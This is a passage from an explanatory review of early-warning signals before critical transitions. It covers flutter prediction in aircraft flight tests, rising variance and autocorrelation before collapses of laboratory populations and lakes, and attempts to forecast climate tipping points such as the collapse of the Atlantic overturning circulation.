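The flutterometer's prediction was too low from the start. It dropped slightly after the first test point and then stayed the same until flutter. Lind's version never corrected the underlying model, so data from the faster test points could not improve the prediction. Lind therefore suggests using the flutterometer at low speeds and relying more on the curve-fitting methods as the aircraft nears the predicted flutter speed.

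Simulations give some idea of whether the ranking would hold for other aircraft. *Flutter Prediction from Flight Flutter Test Data* (Dimitriadis and Cooper, 2001) compared five methods on two simulated models. The most accurate on the simple model was E. Nissim and G. B. Gilyard's method, which estimates the coefficients of the equations of motion from flight data and solves those equations for the flutter speed. On the larger model, damping extrapolation and the envelope function were the most reliable.

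That second result arose partly because the two researchers had not managed to apply the Nissim–Gilyard method to the larger model, a four-engined airliner. In *Comment on Flutter Prediction from Flight Flutter Test Data*, Dimitriadis and Cooper (2006) report that they later obtained good predictions for the airliner with Nissim's help. A test team is still less likely to need an inventor's help with the simpler methods.

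### P-FLEX

The P-FLEX drone weighed 70 kg and had a wingspan of 7 metres. German, French and Hungarian institutions developed it to test active flutter suppression, in which a controller moves the outermost ailerons to damp the vibration. A weight on a rod behind each wingtip tuned the wing to flutter at a speed the drone could reach. In an emergency, springs could shoot the weights forward to raise the flutter speed.

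*Flutter Flight Testing* (Soal, Schwochow and colleagues, 2024) describes how the drone measured its own damping. Sixteen sensor units recorded vibration from turbulence, and an onboard computer estimated the frequency and damping of each mode from the latest 40 seconds of data. The drone had to stay within sight of its pilots, which limited straight flight to 8 to 20 seconds at a time, so the team flew it in circles at a constant bank angle.

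With the suppression controller off, the damping ratio of the mode in which both wings twist together fell from 3.3 per cent at 44 metres per second to 0.4 per cent at 54. A straight line through these two values reaches zero at 55.4 metres per second, while the team's extrapolation gave 56 to 58.

| Basis of prediction | Flutter speed (m/s) |
|---|---|
| Structural model before the ground vibration test | 46 |
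| Model with ground-test data, adjusted after early flights | 56 |
| Simulation published with the flight results | 52 |
| Straight line through the damping at 44 and 54 m/s | 55.4 |
| Team's extrapolation of the measured damping | 56–58 |

The calculated speeds differ by up to 10 metres per second. The 46 in the table was for unsymmetrical flutter, in which the two wings move in opposite directions. In *Updated Aeroservoelastic Model of an Active Flutter Suppression Demonstrator Aircraft*, Kier, Süelözgen and colleagues give different figures for the original model, about 50 for symmetrical flutter and 53 for unsymmetrical flutter. The ground test showed that this model underestimated the mass involved in the symmetrical twisting. With the measured data, the calculated speed rose to about 55.5 for symmetrical flutter and more than 78 for unsymmetrical flutter.

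The table's prediction of 52 metres per second was too low, since the drone later survived 90 seconds at 54 metres per second with the controller off. Predicting too low a speed is safe, but it would have made the team stop early.

The team then tested two controllers designed to suppress flutter. Kier and colleagues report that these extended the drone's speed range to more than 10 per cent above its flutter speed. For the project's last flight, on 26 May 2023, the team planned to find the real flutter speed without active control. The drone was to accelerate to 54 metres per second, then speed up in steps of 1 metre per second until the crew could see flutter.

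*Lessons Learned from Flight Testing Active Flutter Suppression Technologies* (Bartasevicius, Teubl and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs what happened from onboard video and sensor data. The air was very turbulent. Soon after the drone reached 54 metres per second, a gust made the wings vibrate strongly, and the airspeed rose to 56.1. The vibration died out, but about 12 seconds later it returned and grew, and at 55.9 metres per second it damaged the left rod's mount.

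The crew did not notice the damage and continued to 59 metres per second. Bartasevicius and colleagues call this surprising because the speed was well above the one at which they expected flutter. They think the loose left rod was acting as a damper. The crew then slowed down, switched on the controller and accelerated to 61 metres per second before they saw that one rod was missing and the other was hanging loose.

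A separate flutter detector had responded strongly. It compared the twisting of the wings with a reference vibration at the expected flutter frequency, and was meant to react within a second. Its signal peaked at about 1.5 in the controller tests that Bartasevicius and colleagues describe, but exceeded 2.4 during the last flight. This clear sign of flutter did not help the team, because they had little confidence in the detector and frequent gaps in the radio link had left them without current data.

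The damage occurred close to the speed predicted from the damping trend, but it doesn't establish the flutter speed precisely, because the crew could barely keep the airspeed within 3 metres per second of its target in the turbulence. Soal and colleagues also leave open whether the vibration had levelled off at a constant size or was still growing when the mount failed.

Turbulence may also have contributed to the damage before the damping reached zero. The same turbulence makes the torsion mode vibrate about three times as strongly at 0.4 per cent damping as at 3.3 per cent. Bartasevicius and colleagues attribute the drone's earlier survival at 54 metres per second to the calmer air that day.

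Soal and colleagues conclude that the flight confirmed the reliability of both the monitoring system and the simulations. The evidence for the monitoring system is stronger, because it rests on damping that the team measured before the drone reached flutter. Kier and colleagues say their updated model accurately reproduces the measured flutter speed and damping, but they built it after the flights, so this agreement does not test how well the model predicts.

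### Gradual and explosive flutter

Kehoe describes several full-size aircraft whose damping gave useful warnings. The KC-135's damping fell gradually, so the test team stopped in time. An F-16 carrying missiles, bombs and external fuel tanks provided a better check. Its vibration stayed limited in size after the damping reached zero, so the test team could fly it to the point of instability. A straight line through the earlier damping values had predicted that point closely.

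The prediction for this F-16 could be checked so clearly because its flutter was a safe Hopf bifurcation. When flutter would grow until the structure broke, test teams try to avoid reaching it, even though reaching it would show whether their prediction was right. Kehoe's history also covers selected cases rather than a representative sample, so we can't calculate a success rate from it.

The early amplitude method had a mixed record. German teams used it successfully on several aircraft before a Junkers Ju 90 fluttered and crashed in 1938. Engineers at Wright Field in the United States tried it on a Cessna AT-8 in November 1941 and avoided destructive flutter "by the narrowest of margins", in Kehoe's words.

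A plot of amplitude can make a test look safer than it is. Suppose the damping falls in a straight line from its value at very low speed to zero at the flutter speed. Amplitude is inversely proportional to damping, so it doubles by half the flutter speed, then reaches five times its original value at 80 per cent and ten times at 90 per cent. Most of the rise therefore comes close to the flutter speed. A plot of one divided by the amplitude would be a straight line, which is easier to extrapolate.

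Other tests missed flutter because they did not disturb the aircraft strongly enough. In 1986, a team tested a Transavia PL-12 using control-surface pulses and natural turbulence, and no flutter occurred. On a later flight in rough weather, the rudder and tail boom began to oscillate violently. The rudder pulses in the 1950s test were also too weak to set off flutter.

Weak excitation can hide flutter in two ways. If the critical mode hardly vibrates, engineers can't measure its damping or see it fall. Flutter may also need a large push to start. In some dangerous Hopf bifurcations, vibrations above a certain size grow even below the threshold, though smaller ones still die away. A test with small disturbances would then correctly measure positive damping but miss the danger. Kehoe's account doesn't show which explanation applies to these two aircraft.

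In explosive flutter, an aircraft can go from stable to unstable within a few knots because its damping collapses suddenly. Strong excitation does not solve this problem, because there may be no sign of the collapse to measure at the last safe test point. A speaker at a 1975 flutter-testing symposium warned that the techniques of the time might not predict explosive flutter. Twenty years later, Kehoe still doubted that engineers could predict a sudden loss of damping between test points accurately and early enough to avoid flutter.

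In the P-FLEX flights, the drone's torsion mode lost on average 0.29 percentage points of damping for each additional metre per second of airspeed, so steps of 1 metre per second were small enough to follow the decline. In the simplified wing of the previous section, by contrast, all the damping disappears within the last 0.3 per cent of the flutter speed, which is less than 0.2 metres per second at P-FLEX's speed. Even in the earlier, calmer flight, the drone's autopilot held the speed only to within 1 metre per second.

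Aircraft have continued to flutter despite better calculations and instruments. Kehoe lists a T-46A trainer whose ailerons fluttered in 1986, during a flight to find the right balance weights for them. The vertical fin fluttered on both the F-117 stealth fighter and the E-6, a US Navy aircraft.

### How long must a recording be?

Damping is also hard to measure when it falls gradually. Dessena, Pontillo and colleagues (2025), in *Damping Identification Sensitivity in Flutter Speed Estimation*, call it the most troublesome property of a mode to identify. They analysed the same ground vibration data from a flexible model wing with three techniques and calculated a flutter speed from each technique's results. The speeds from two techniques differed from the third's by up to 3 and 5 per cent. Nobody flew the wing to flutter, so these are differences between calculations.

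Part of the difficulty comes from the recording's limited length. If steady turbulence drives a lightly damped mode and the sensors add no noise, the standard error of the recovery rate k is at best about √(k/T), where T is the length of the recording. The relative error is therefore at best about 1/√(kT), which grows as k falls toward zero at flutter.

For P-FLEX, with 40 seconds of data behind each estimate, this formula gives a standard error of about 11 per cent of the damping at 44 metres per second and 34 per cent at 54 metres per second. The percentage rises because the damping falls faster than the absolute error, which shrinks from 0.37 to 0.14 percentage points of damping ratio. The smaller absolute error fits the observation by Soal and colleagues that the uncertainty decreased toward flutter, which they attribute to stronger vibration.

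A longer recording reduces the measurement error, but only slowly. Even if the team had used all 90 seconds that the drone spent at 54 metres per second, two standard errors on either side of 0.4 per cent would span 0.22 to 0.58 per cent. With the value at 44 metres per second held fixed, the straight-line prediction would then range from 54.7 to 56.1 metres per second. The gap between 55.4 metres per second and the lower end of the team's estimate is therefore within the measurement error.

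Very close to flutter, even the sign of the damping is uncertain. Méndez (2026), in *Physics-constrained identification of near-flutter aeroelastic damping from finite records*, studied this problem in a single-author preprint that rests entirely on computation. Its recordings contain a vibration that grows or dies away freely, plus random measurement noise. Near zero damping, the standard error of the recovery rate is approximately:

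√24 / (R√N T)

Here R is the ratio of the vibration's amplitude to the noise, and N is the number of readings. At a fixed sampling rate, N grows in proportion to T, so making the recording four times as long cuts the error to one eighth. If the recovery rate is ten times smaller, the recording must be about 4.6 times as long to determine the rate's sign equally well.

The frequency is much easier to measure than the recovery rate, because a small error in it adds up over many cycles to a visible shift in timing. In a long recording, the frequency in radians per second and the recovery rate per second have about the same absolute error. An error of 0.01 hardly matters for a frequency of 82 but can easily reverse the sign of a recovery rate of 0.003.

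Méndez simulated an aerofoil, a two-dimensional wing section, at Mach 0.85. At a speed 0.06 per cent above the flutter speed, the vibration's envelope changed by only about 1.3 per cent over 60 cycles. Méndez also calculated how long a recording must be to give at least a 95 per cent chance of getting the sign of the damping right. At 0.19 per cent from the flutter speed, 15 cycles were enough when the vibration was about 30 times as strong as the noise, but 60 were needed when it was only about three times as strong. These figures are probably optimistic for real flights, where gusts keep disturbing the vibration during the recording.

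Computer simulations can also get the sign of the damping wrong. In Méndez's calculations at that same speed just above flutter, the vibration appeared to die away with 50 steps per cycle but grew with 100 or 200. The frequency from the coarse calculation differed from the finest one by only 0.34 per cent, so checking only the frequency would have given an engineer little reason to distrust the result.

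Méndez proposes using the well-measured frequency to improve the damping estimate. In the simulated aerofoil, the relation between frequency and damping was nearly linear as the speed increased. Requiring the estimate to fit this relation made it almost four times as precise and cut the necessary recording from 15 cycles to 5 in the first of the two cases above. The Zimmerman–Weissenburger flutter margin also uses frequency, but Méndez's method requires the relation between frequency and damping to be known in advance. Méndez tested the method on artificial recordings that followed the relation found in the simulation, and warns that a sufficiently wrong relation could reverse the sign of the estimated damping.

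## Do rising variance and autocorrelation appear before populations and lakes collapse?

Unlike flight-test engineers, ecologists can seldom disturb a system and time its recovery, so they usually look for rising variance and autocorrelation in a single record of its natural fluctuations. When researchers deliberately pushed populations and lakes toward collapse, these signals appeared before the collapse. In long-term records from lakes that nobody manipulated, however, they have done little better than chance.

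### From a record to a warning

*Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series* (Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues, 2012) sets out the standard analysis and applies it to simulated data from a model of a grazed resource. The resource grows back while the grazing rate rises slowly over 1,000 time steps. It loses stability at a fold bifurcation when the grazing rate reaches 2.604, and it collapses at about step 970.

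The analyst first cuts the record off just before the collapse and checks that the readings are evenly spaced. Filling gaps by interpolation makes neighbouring values more alike, which raises the autocorrelation.

Dakos and colleagues then remove the trend by subtracting a weighted moving average, and slide a window along the residuals. The window covers half the record, or 485 readings, and moves forward one reading at a time. They calculate the standard deviation and the lag-1 autocorrelation at each position, which gives a curve for each indicator.

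Kendall's rank correlation, written τ, measures how consistently such a curve rises. For n values in time order:

τ = (C − D) / [n(n − 1)/2]

C is the number of pairs in which the later value is higher, and D is the number in which it is lower. A curve that always rises has a τ of 1, and one that always falls has −1. For example, the values 0.30, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.60 form six pairs, of which five rise and one falls, so τ is 0.67. Only the order of the values counts, so τ doesn't measure how far the indicator has risen. In the simulated record, the autocorrelation had a τ of 0.94.

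A high τ can appear even when the system isn't changing. Neighbouring windows share all but one reading, so the curves drift smoothly up or down, and a smooth drift gives a large τ. Dakos and colleagues therefore fit a statistical model with constant properties to the residuals and use it to generate 1,000 artificial series of the same length, none of which is approaching a threshold. They run each series through the same windows and compare its τ with that of the original series.

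By this test, the chance of getting such a strong rise in autocorrelation without a threshold was at most 1 in 1,000. For the rise in standard deviation, the chance was 7.3 per cent, above the usual 5 per cent cutoff for significance, even though the simulated system was heading for a fold. The skewness (lopsidedness) of the fluctuations had a τ of −0.48, which did not differ significantly from chance.

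Detrending matters because a drifting average can look like critical slowing down. Suppose successive readings are independent, with a variance of 1, but their average rises by 4 units across the window. The drift adds 4²/12, or 1.33, to the variance and raises the lag-1 autocorrelation from 0 to about 0.57. If the drift begins halfway through the record, both indicators rise steadily as the window moves into it.

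Subtracting a very flexible curve from the data can hide the warning, because the curve follows the slow swings that weak recovery produces. When Dakos and colleagues varied the smoothing, the standard deviation fell as the collapse approached for some of the most flexible curves and rose strongly for most others. The autocorrelation rose with every combination of smoothing and window length they tried.

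Long windows also leave few independent comparisons. When the window is half as long as the record, only two windows fit without overlapping, so the 486 points on each curve amount to little more than a comparison of the record's first half with its second.

An analyst who tries many settings and reports the steepest rise will find warnings too often. Dakos and colleagues recommend choosing settings based on the characteristics of the record, then checking how much the result depends on them. Even then, the analyst needs hindsight to cut the record just before the collapse, whereas someone monitoring a lake today doesn't know how close it is to collapsing.

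### Laboratory populations

In *Early warning signals of extinction in deteriorating environments*, Drake and Griffen (2010) caused laboratory populations of water fleas, which are small pond crustaceans, to collapse by gradually reducing their food. They kept other populations as a reference. Four statistical indicators showed signs of the approaching threshold as early as 110 days, or about eight generations, before the populations reached it. Two indices that combined several indicators predicted it better.

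The water fleas' numbers were still settling down when their food supply began to fall, and this settling also changed the indicators. Drake and Griffen found that the signals were harder to read without reference populations to compare them with.

In *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012) argue that the water fleas' decline was probably a transcritical bifurcation, in which the population shrinks continuously to zero instead of jumping there, as it does in the kind of collapse that worries ecologists most. The simplest example is x' = rx − x², where r falls as conditions get worse. The equilibrium population and the recovery rate both equal r, so counting the animals would give as much warning as any measure of recovery. Dai and colleagues add that the experiment did not locate the threshold directly, which makes the figure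 of 110 days less certain.

In *Recovery rates reflect distance to a tipping point in a living system*, Veraart, Faassen and colleagues (2012) ran an experiment closer to an engineer's flutter test. They grew cyanobacteria, which live by photosynthesis, under increasingly strong light. Too much light impairs photosynthesis, but the cells in a dense culture shade one another. Losing cells exposes the rest to more light, so if the light is strong enough, the whole population can collapse.

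The researchers repeatedly diluted the culture slightly and timed its recovery. Over a large range of light levels, recovery slowed as the culture approached the critical level. The autocorrelation of its small natural fluctuations also rose. This is useful evidence for the standard analysis because the researchers could compare autocorrelation, an indirect measure of recovery, with recovery times measured directly in the same culture.

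Dai and colleagues object that this experiment did not locate its threshold directly either. A later experiment, *Hysteresis in an experimental phytoplankton population*, partly addresses this objection. It found that light-stressed cyanobacteria have two alternative stable states and recover along a different path from the one they declined along, as a system with a fold should.

Dai and colleagues grew baker's yeast in a sucrose solution and mapped the threshold for collapse before they looked for warning signals. Yeast cells break down sucrose outside their walls, so each cell benefits from the sugar its neighbours release, and cells grow about 40 per cent faster at intermediate densities than at low ones. Each day, the researchers moved a small fraction of each culture into fresh solution. At a dilution factor of 750, they kept one cell in 750, so the population had to grow 750-fold in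 a day to maintain its size.

They started yeast cultures at many densities for each of eight dilution factors. At a factor of 250, the yeast always survived. Between 500 and about 1,600, cultures that started above a critical density settled at a stable level, and those that started below it died out. As the dilution factor rose, the stable density fell and the critical density rose until the two met at a fold bifurcation, beyond which every culture died out.

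In a second test, the researchers measured how much disturbance the yeast could survive by adding 30 grams of salt per litre for one day. Cultures at low dilution factors recovered, but those at higher factors died, even though these factors were still below the fold.

Dai and colleagues looked for the signals by following at least 46 cultures at each dilution factor for five days after the cultures had settled. Fluctuations in density began to grow substantially at a dilution factor of around 1,000, about 60 per cent of the way to the fold. Their standard deviation more than doubled, and it more than quadrupled as a fraction of the average density, which was falling at the same time.

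The autocorrelation time, 1/k for a recovery rate k, rose from less than two days to more than a week once the dilution factor exceeded 1,200. These numbers are reasonably consistent, since a recovery time 3.5 times as long should make the standard deviation about 1.9 times as large if the random disturbances stay the same. The researchers also timed the cultures' return to the stable density and found that it slowed.

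Skewness did not change systematically. Earlier theory had predicted that fluctuations would become lopsided near a fold, because the bowl flattens more on the side facing the collapse. In the researchers' model of the yeast, both sides flattened and skewness became smaller.

The experiment measured how strong the signals are at a given distance from a fold, much as a series of test points does for an aircraft. Because each culture stayed at one fixed dilution factor, the experiment doesn't show how long before a collapse the signals appear, or whether someone watching a single declining culture would notice them in time.

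Mixing between populations can also weaken the signals. When researchers connected yeast populations so that cells could spread between them, two fluctuation-based indicators again rose before collapse, but less than in isolated populations. This may be because dispersal evens out local differences. The distance the yeast needed to return to normal density beside a patch of poor habitat worked well as a signal in these connected populations, increasing substantially before the collapse.

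### Peter Lake

The best-known test on a whole ecosystem took place at Peter Lake, in Michigan's Upper Peninsula. The lake covers 2.7 hectares and was joined to the smaller Paul Lake until researchers built an earthen dike between them for experiments. Paul Lake, which has the same weather, serves as a reference.

*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) describes how Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually added largemouth bass to Peter Lake over three years to push it from one state to another. At the start, sunfish and other small fish dominated the lake, and there were few adult bass. This state can maintain itself because small fish eat young bass or compete with them for food. Once there are enough adult bass, they protect their young by eating the small fish.

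Warning signals appeared in Peter Lake more than a year before its food web finished changing. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes report that both variance and autocorrelation rose in data on water quality and plankton, the tiny organisms that drift in the water. In *Zooplankton provide early warning of a regime shift*, Pace, Carpenter and colleagues (2012) identify zooplankton, the animals in the plankton, as a source of the warning. Changes in the fish affect zooplankton quickly because small fish eat them.

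The researchers counted the lead time back from the end of the change, and the signals appeared while the food web was already reorganising. A manager trying to stop the bass from taking over would need to know how long before the threshold the signals appeared, which may have been much less than a year.

Paul Lake is also an imperfect control. Adult bass already dominated it, so it was in the state Peter Lake was heading toward. Comparing the lakes can rule out an unusual summer as the cause of the signals, since both would have responded to the weather, but it can't show how much Peter Lake would have fluctuated without the added bass.

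In *Early warning signal for ecosystem catastrophe detected* (2011), the University of Wisconsin–Madison's announcement of the results, Carpenter said that the method requires intense, continuous monitoring of a lake's chemistry, physical properties and living things. He doubted that this would be practical for every threatened ecosystem, but pointed out that such changes to an ecosystem are costly and hard to reverse.

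In 2015, researchers used Peter Lake again to test whether a warning could lead to useful action. *Time scale of resilience loss* describes the set-up. Every day from 1 June, they added nitrogen and 3 milligrams of phosphorus per square metre to the surface water to cause an algal bloom. Instruments in both lakes measured the water's fluorescence, which indicates the amount of algae, every five minutes from 9 May to 4 September.

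In an experiment reported in 2017, Michael Pace and colleagues added nutrients to Peter Lake and stopped when the warning signals crossed limits they had set in advance. The lake's algal pigments soon fell to levels similar to those in the unfertilised Paul Lake. A third lake continued to receive nutrients and developed a large bloom.

This trial avoided the hindsight problem because the researchers had to decide as the data came in, so they could not choose afterwards where the record ended. It also showed that a warning can come early enough to be useful, although a bloom had already begun by then and the researchers reversed it rather than preventing it.

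The trial doesn't show how much the timing mattered. Cutting off nutrients would reduce algae in most lakes whether or not a threshold was near, and the researchers had no similar lake where they cut off nutrients later. With only one lake for each treatment, differences between the lakes may also have contributed to the result.

### Records from lakes nobody manipulated

Field records are a harder test, and surveys of them disagree. *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* (Dakos, Boulton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed studies that looked for warning signals in real data. The literature search covered 2004 to April 2023 and returned 887 publications, not all of them relevant. The signals performed well in most of the case studies reviewed.

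Many such studies start with a known collapse and look backwards, which makes success more likely. In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) also included records with no collapse. They collected long-term plankton counts from nine lakes, including Windermere in England, Lake Kinneret in Israel and Lake Kasumigaura in Japan. They tested whether each method gave a warning before a collapse and no warning otherwise.

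O'Brien and colleagues first had to decide which lakes had crossed a threshold. A sudden change in the nutrient supply can change a lake suddenly without any loss of stability, so they looked for several kinds of evidence: a break in the plankton counts over time, a matching break when they plotted the counts against environmental conditions, and two separate clusters of values. They also checked for signs that the lake had different states under the same conditions. They ran these checks separately for the phytoplankton (algae and bacteria that photosynthesize) and the zooplankton that eat them.

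Only 4 of the 18 cases qualified: the phytoplankton in Kinneret and Lake Washington, and the zooplankton in Kasumigaura and Lake Monona. This classification gave 44 plankton records that ended just before a threshold and 242 that did not. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that it is a best guess, because a steep but continuous response to the environment can look almost the same as a threshold in field data.

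On yearly data from single groups of plankton, the standard sliding window classified only 29 per cent of records correctly (95 per cent interval 14 to 51 per cent). On monthly data, its accuracy was not clearly different from chance. Among the single-record indicators in sliding windows, lag-1 autocorrelation detected real transitions most reliably.

The expanding window method did somewhat better. It keeps all the earlier data and gives a warning when an indicator rises more than two standard deviations above its past average for at least two readings. When O'Brien and colleagues applied it to several plankton groups together, it was right for 59 per cent of monthly records (interval 38 to 77 per cent) and 71 per cent of yearly ones (47 to 87 per cent). These were the best results of any method, but with intervals this wide, even they may be due to chance.

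An overall success rate can hide the fact that a method nearly always gives a warning, or almost never does, so the table separates hits (warnings before a real transition) from false alarms. EWSNet is a neural network trained on simulated transitions. The scaled version first converts every record to the same range of values. The third indicator, eigenMAF, combines the plankton groups to bring out their most strongly autocorrelated fluctuations. O'Brien and colleagues found that it had the best balance across both kinds of record.

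| Indicator | Data | Hits | False alarms | Hits minus false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWSNet, unscaled | Monthly | 92% | 80% | +12 |
| EWSNet, unscaled | Yearly | 88% | 94% | −6 |
| EWSNet, scaled | Monthly | 12% | 23% | −11 |
| EWSNet, scaled | Yearly | 8% | 3% | +5 |
| eigenMAF | Monthly | 62% | 51% | +11 |
| eigenMAF | Yearly | 70% | 48% | +22 |

A coin toss would score zero in the last column. The unscaled network detected almost every transition but also gave a warning for most records without a transition. Rescaling the data reversed this pattern without making the network much more informative. EigenMAF scored better, at 22, but would still give a false alarm in about half of the records where no threshold was near.

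For each method, O'Brien and colleagues chose the way of removing trends and seasonal patterns that gave the most correct predictions in the lakes that did go through a transition. A lake manager could not make that choice beforehand, so these results are biased in the methods' favor. Removing seasonal patterns can also cause false signals when a plankton group is nearly absent for much of the year.

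In other respects the test was harsh. O'Brien and colleagues used EWSNet without adapting it to lakes, although its developers recommend doing so. They also treated most plankton groups as equally informative about the lake. The survey is therefore better evidence of how the signals perform on whatever data are available than of whether lakes slow down before a fold.

Results from other field data are also mixed. *Early Detection of Ecosystem Regime Shifts* compared several methods on an ecological record. Some gave clear warnings, while others gave none or gave one too late for managers to act. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe a more encouraging case from lake sediments, in which the fluctuations became larger and more lopsided years before the lake turned permanently cloudy. Before that change, the lake had been flickering, or switching between clear and cloudy water.

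Flickering is a different kind of warning from slow recovery, because a flickering lake has already visited its new state. The variance can also be misleading at this stage. In a second simulation by Dakos and colleagues, which ran for 10,000 steps, the standard deviation rose until about step 8,000 and then fell, because the system was spending most of its time in the new state. An analyst who saw only the last part of the record might have thought the danger was passing.

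In their 2026 review, Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes conclude that the signals are not yet a working forecasting tool. Many monitoring programmes produce records that are too short or too coarse. One critical challenge they list is testing the signals on transitions that have not yet happened.

### Why the experiments worked better

The experimenters gradually reduced the food or raised the light, as in the theory, so they knew what was pushing their system and in which direction. Natural lakes face several pressures at once, and these often change in steps or bursts. A single unusual year can push a lake out of its normal state without any gradual loss of stability. If most sudden changes in lakes happen this way, as the 4 cases out of 18 suggest, even a perfect measure of recovery would miss many of them.

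Sampling also made a large difference, but once readings are close together, taking more of them over the same period adds little precision. The standard error of a recovery rate k estimated from autocorrelation is then about √(2k/T), where T is the length of the record, so it doesn't depend on the number of readings. Suppose a disturbance in a lake's algae shrinks to 37 per cent of its size in five days, so k is 0.2 per day. The 119 days of five-minute data from Peter Lake would then give k with a standard error of about 29 per cent, while one reading a day over the same period would give about 32 per cent.

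Very frequent readings still help average out instrument noise, but for the estimate it matters more that the interval between readings is shorter than the recovery time. In the same example, the correlation between readings is 0.82 when they are one day apart and only about 0.002 when they are a month apart. Monthly plankton counts would contain almost no information about this recovery, however many decades they covered, and could reveal only slower processes.

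Yearly records are also short. Those in the lake survey covered 9 to 30 years, with a median of 17, so a window half as long as a typical record contains about eight readings. If the true autocorrelation is 0.5, the standard error with eight readings is at least 0.3, so an apparent rise from 0.2 to 0.8 would be within the normal scatter.

The yeast researchers avoided this problem by using many copies of the same population. Near the fold, five daily readings from one culture would give an estimate of the recovery rate with a standard error about twice the rate itself. With 46 cultures, the standard error falls to about 30 per cent of the rate. A lake manager has only one lake, and waiting for more data leaves less time to act.

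Reference populations and lakes let the experimenters recognise changes unrelated to the threshold. A warm summer can make algae fluctuate more in every lake in a region, so a rise in variance that also appears in an undisturbed reference lake is no reason for alarm. Artificial time series can't replace a reference lake because they show only how often a trend would arise by chance under constant conditions, without the effects of that year's weather.

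Finally, the experimenters could choose what to measure. A laboratory culture has only one species, so its density is the obvious variable, but a lake has dozens of plankton groups. Theory predicts that some groups slow down much more than others before a collapse, and some may not slow down at all. The groups with long records may not be the ones that do.

O'Brien and colleagues explain that a mathematical model of the lake could identify the most informative groups, but that many managers don't have one. They also question whether managers with a model would learn anything extra from the warning signals.

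## Can the signals tell how close a climate tipping point is?

Climate scientists look for the same signals as ecologists and call the thresholds tipping points. Several studies have found these signals in parts of today's climate, but nobody has used them to reliably predict when a tipping point will be reached. Estimates of when the Atlantic Ocean's overturning circulation could tip range from the middle of this century to several thousand years from now.

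### Ancient climate shifts

Researchers can test the signals on past abrupt changes, where the outcome is known. In 2008, Vasilis Dakos and colleagues looked for slowing down in records from the periods before eight ancient climate shifts. One was the end of "greenhouse" Earth about 34 million years ago, when a tropical climate gave way to an icy one. The data for that shift came from sediment cores drilled in the tropical Pacific, and Thompson considers the result an excellent prediction.

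In *Early warning of climate tipping points from critical slowing down* (2012), Lenton, Livina and colleagues checked how far such results depend on the analyst's choices by reanalysing three records from the end of the last ice age with different window lengths and ways of removing the trend. They found robust signs of slowing before one of the changes in these records, the abrupt warming that ended a cold period called the Younger Dryas.

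Flickering has also preceded a climate shift. North Africa was much wetter than today until several thousand years ago. *Early warning signals of the termination of the African Humid Period(s)* describes extreme events, each lasting 20 to 80 years, that began more than a thousand years before the wet period ended. An earlier wet period, about 379,000 years ago, ended similarly. The flickering makes it hard to say exactly when either transition began, so the lead time is approximate.

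The rapid warmings during the last ice age (Dansgaard–Oeschger events) are more controversial. If the climate was gradually losing stability before each one, ice cores should show slower recovery from disturbances beforehand. If chance disturbances pushed a still-stable climate into another state, there may have been nothing to detect. Dakos and colleagues pointed out in a 2024 review that both explanations can be partly right, because a smaller disturbance can tip the climate once its stability has fallen.

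Ancient records can also produce false signals. Burrowing animals mix the layers of sediment on the sea floor, and isotopes spread between layers of ice. Both processes smooth the record, which lowers its variance and raises its autocorrelation. *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points* (Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues, 2025) explains that the amount of smoothing depends on how fast sediment or snow builds up, which often changes with the climate. A drop in snowfall could therefore raise the autocorrelation in an ice core even if the climate recovered from disturbances as quickly as before.

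Like many of the lake studies, most of these tests start from a known abrupt change, so they reveal little about false alarms. Rietkerk and colleagues compare a warning signal to a car alarm. A burglary will usually set it off, but most alarms have a more ordinary cause, such as a passing truck.

### The Atlantic overturning circulation

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, or AMOC, carries warm, salty water north near the surface. In the far North Atlantic the water cools, sinks and flows back south at depth. Salt helps sustain the circulation by making the water denser. If meltwater or rain dilutes the surface water, less of it sinks, the weaker current brings less salt, and the surface becomes fresher still. In many models this feedback gives the AMOC two stable states, and slowly adding fresh water makes it collapse at a fold bifurcation.

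Scientists have measured the AMOC continuously only since 2004, and simulations suggest that this record is far too short to warn of a collapse. In *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014) added fresh water to the North Atlantic in a full climate model. They found warnings up to 250 years before the collapse, but detecting them required about 550 years of monitoring.

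Researchers therefore use a longer record as a stand-in, or "fingerprint". The usual choice is the sea-surface temperature of the subpolar gyre, a region of the North Atlantic south of Greenland that gets less heat when the AMOC weakens. In *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023) took monthly temperatures from 1870 to 2020 and subtracted the average for each calendar month to remove the seasonal cycle. They then subtracted twice the change in global average temperature to remove the effect of global warming. They chose the factor of two because it gave the best match to other estimates of the AMOC between 1957 and 2004. An earlier version of the fingerprint subtracted the global change only once.

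In 2021, Niklas Boers reported significant signs of declining stability in several such fingerprints. The trend suggested that the AMOC was moving toward a tipping point but did not indicate when it would get there.

### From a trend to a date

To get a date, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen assumed that the AMOC was approaching a fold, and described the fingerprint X with the equation:

dX = −[A(X − m)² + λ] dt + σ dB

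Here λ is the control parameter, which starts below zero and reaches the fold at λ = 0. A sets how fast the system responds, m is the value of the fingerprint at the fold, and the last term adds random disturbances. The recovery rate is 2√(A|λ|), so if λ rises steadily, the square of the rate falls linearly and reaches zero at the date of the tipping point.

One of their two methods applies this reasoning directly. They slid a window along the record, removed a linear trend within each window, and calculated the recovery rate and the strength of the disturbances from the variance and autocorrelation. They then looked for the window length and starting year that best fitted a steady decline. The best fit had a 55-year window and a decline that began in 1924 and would reach zero in 2057.

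In the fitted model, the recovery rate was about 3.1 per year before 1924, so a disturbance shrank to 37 per cent of its size in four months. By 1995, the centre of the last 50-year window, the rate had fallen to about 2.1 per year and the same recovery took nearly six months. The line is based on 71 years of estimated decline, and the forecast extends it by another 62 years.

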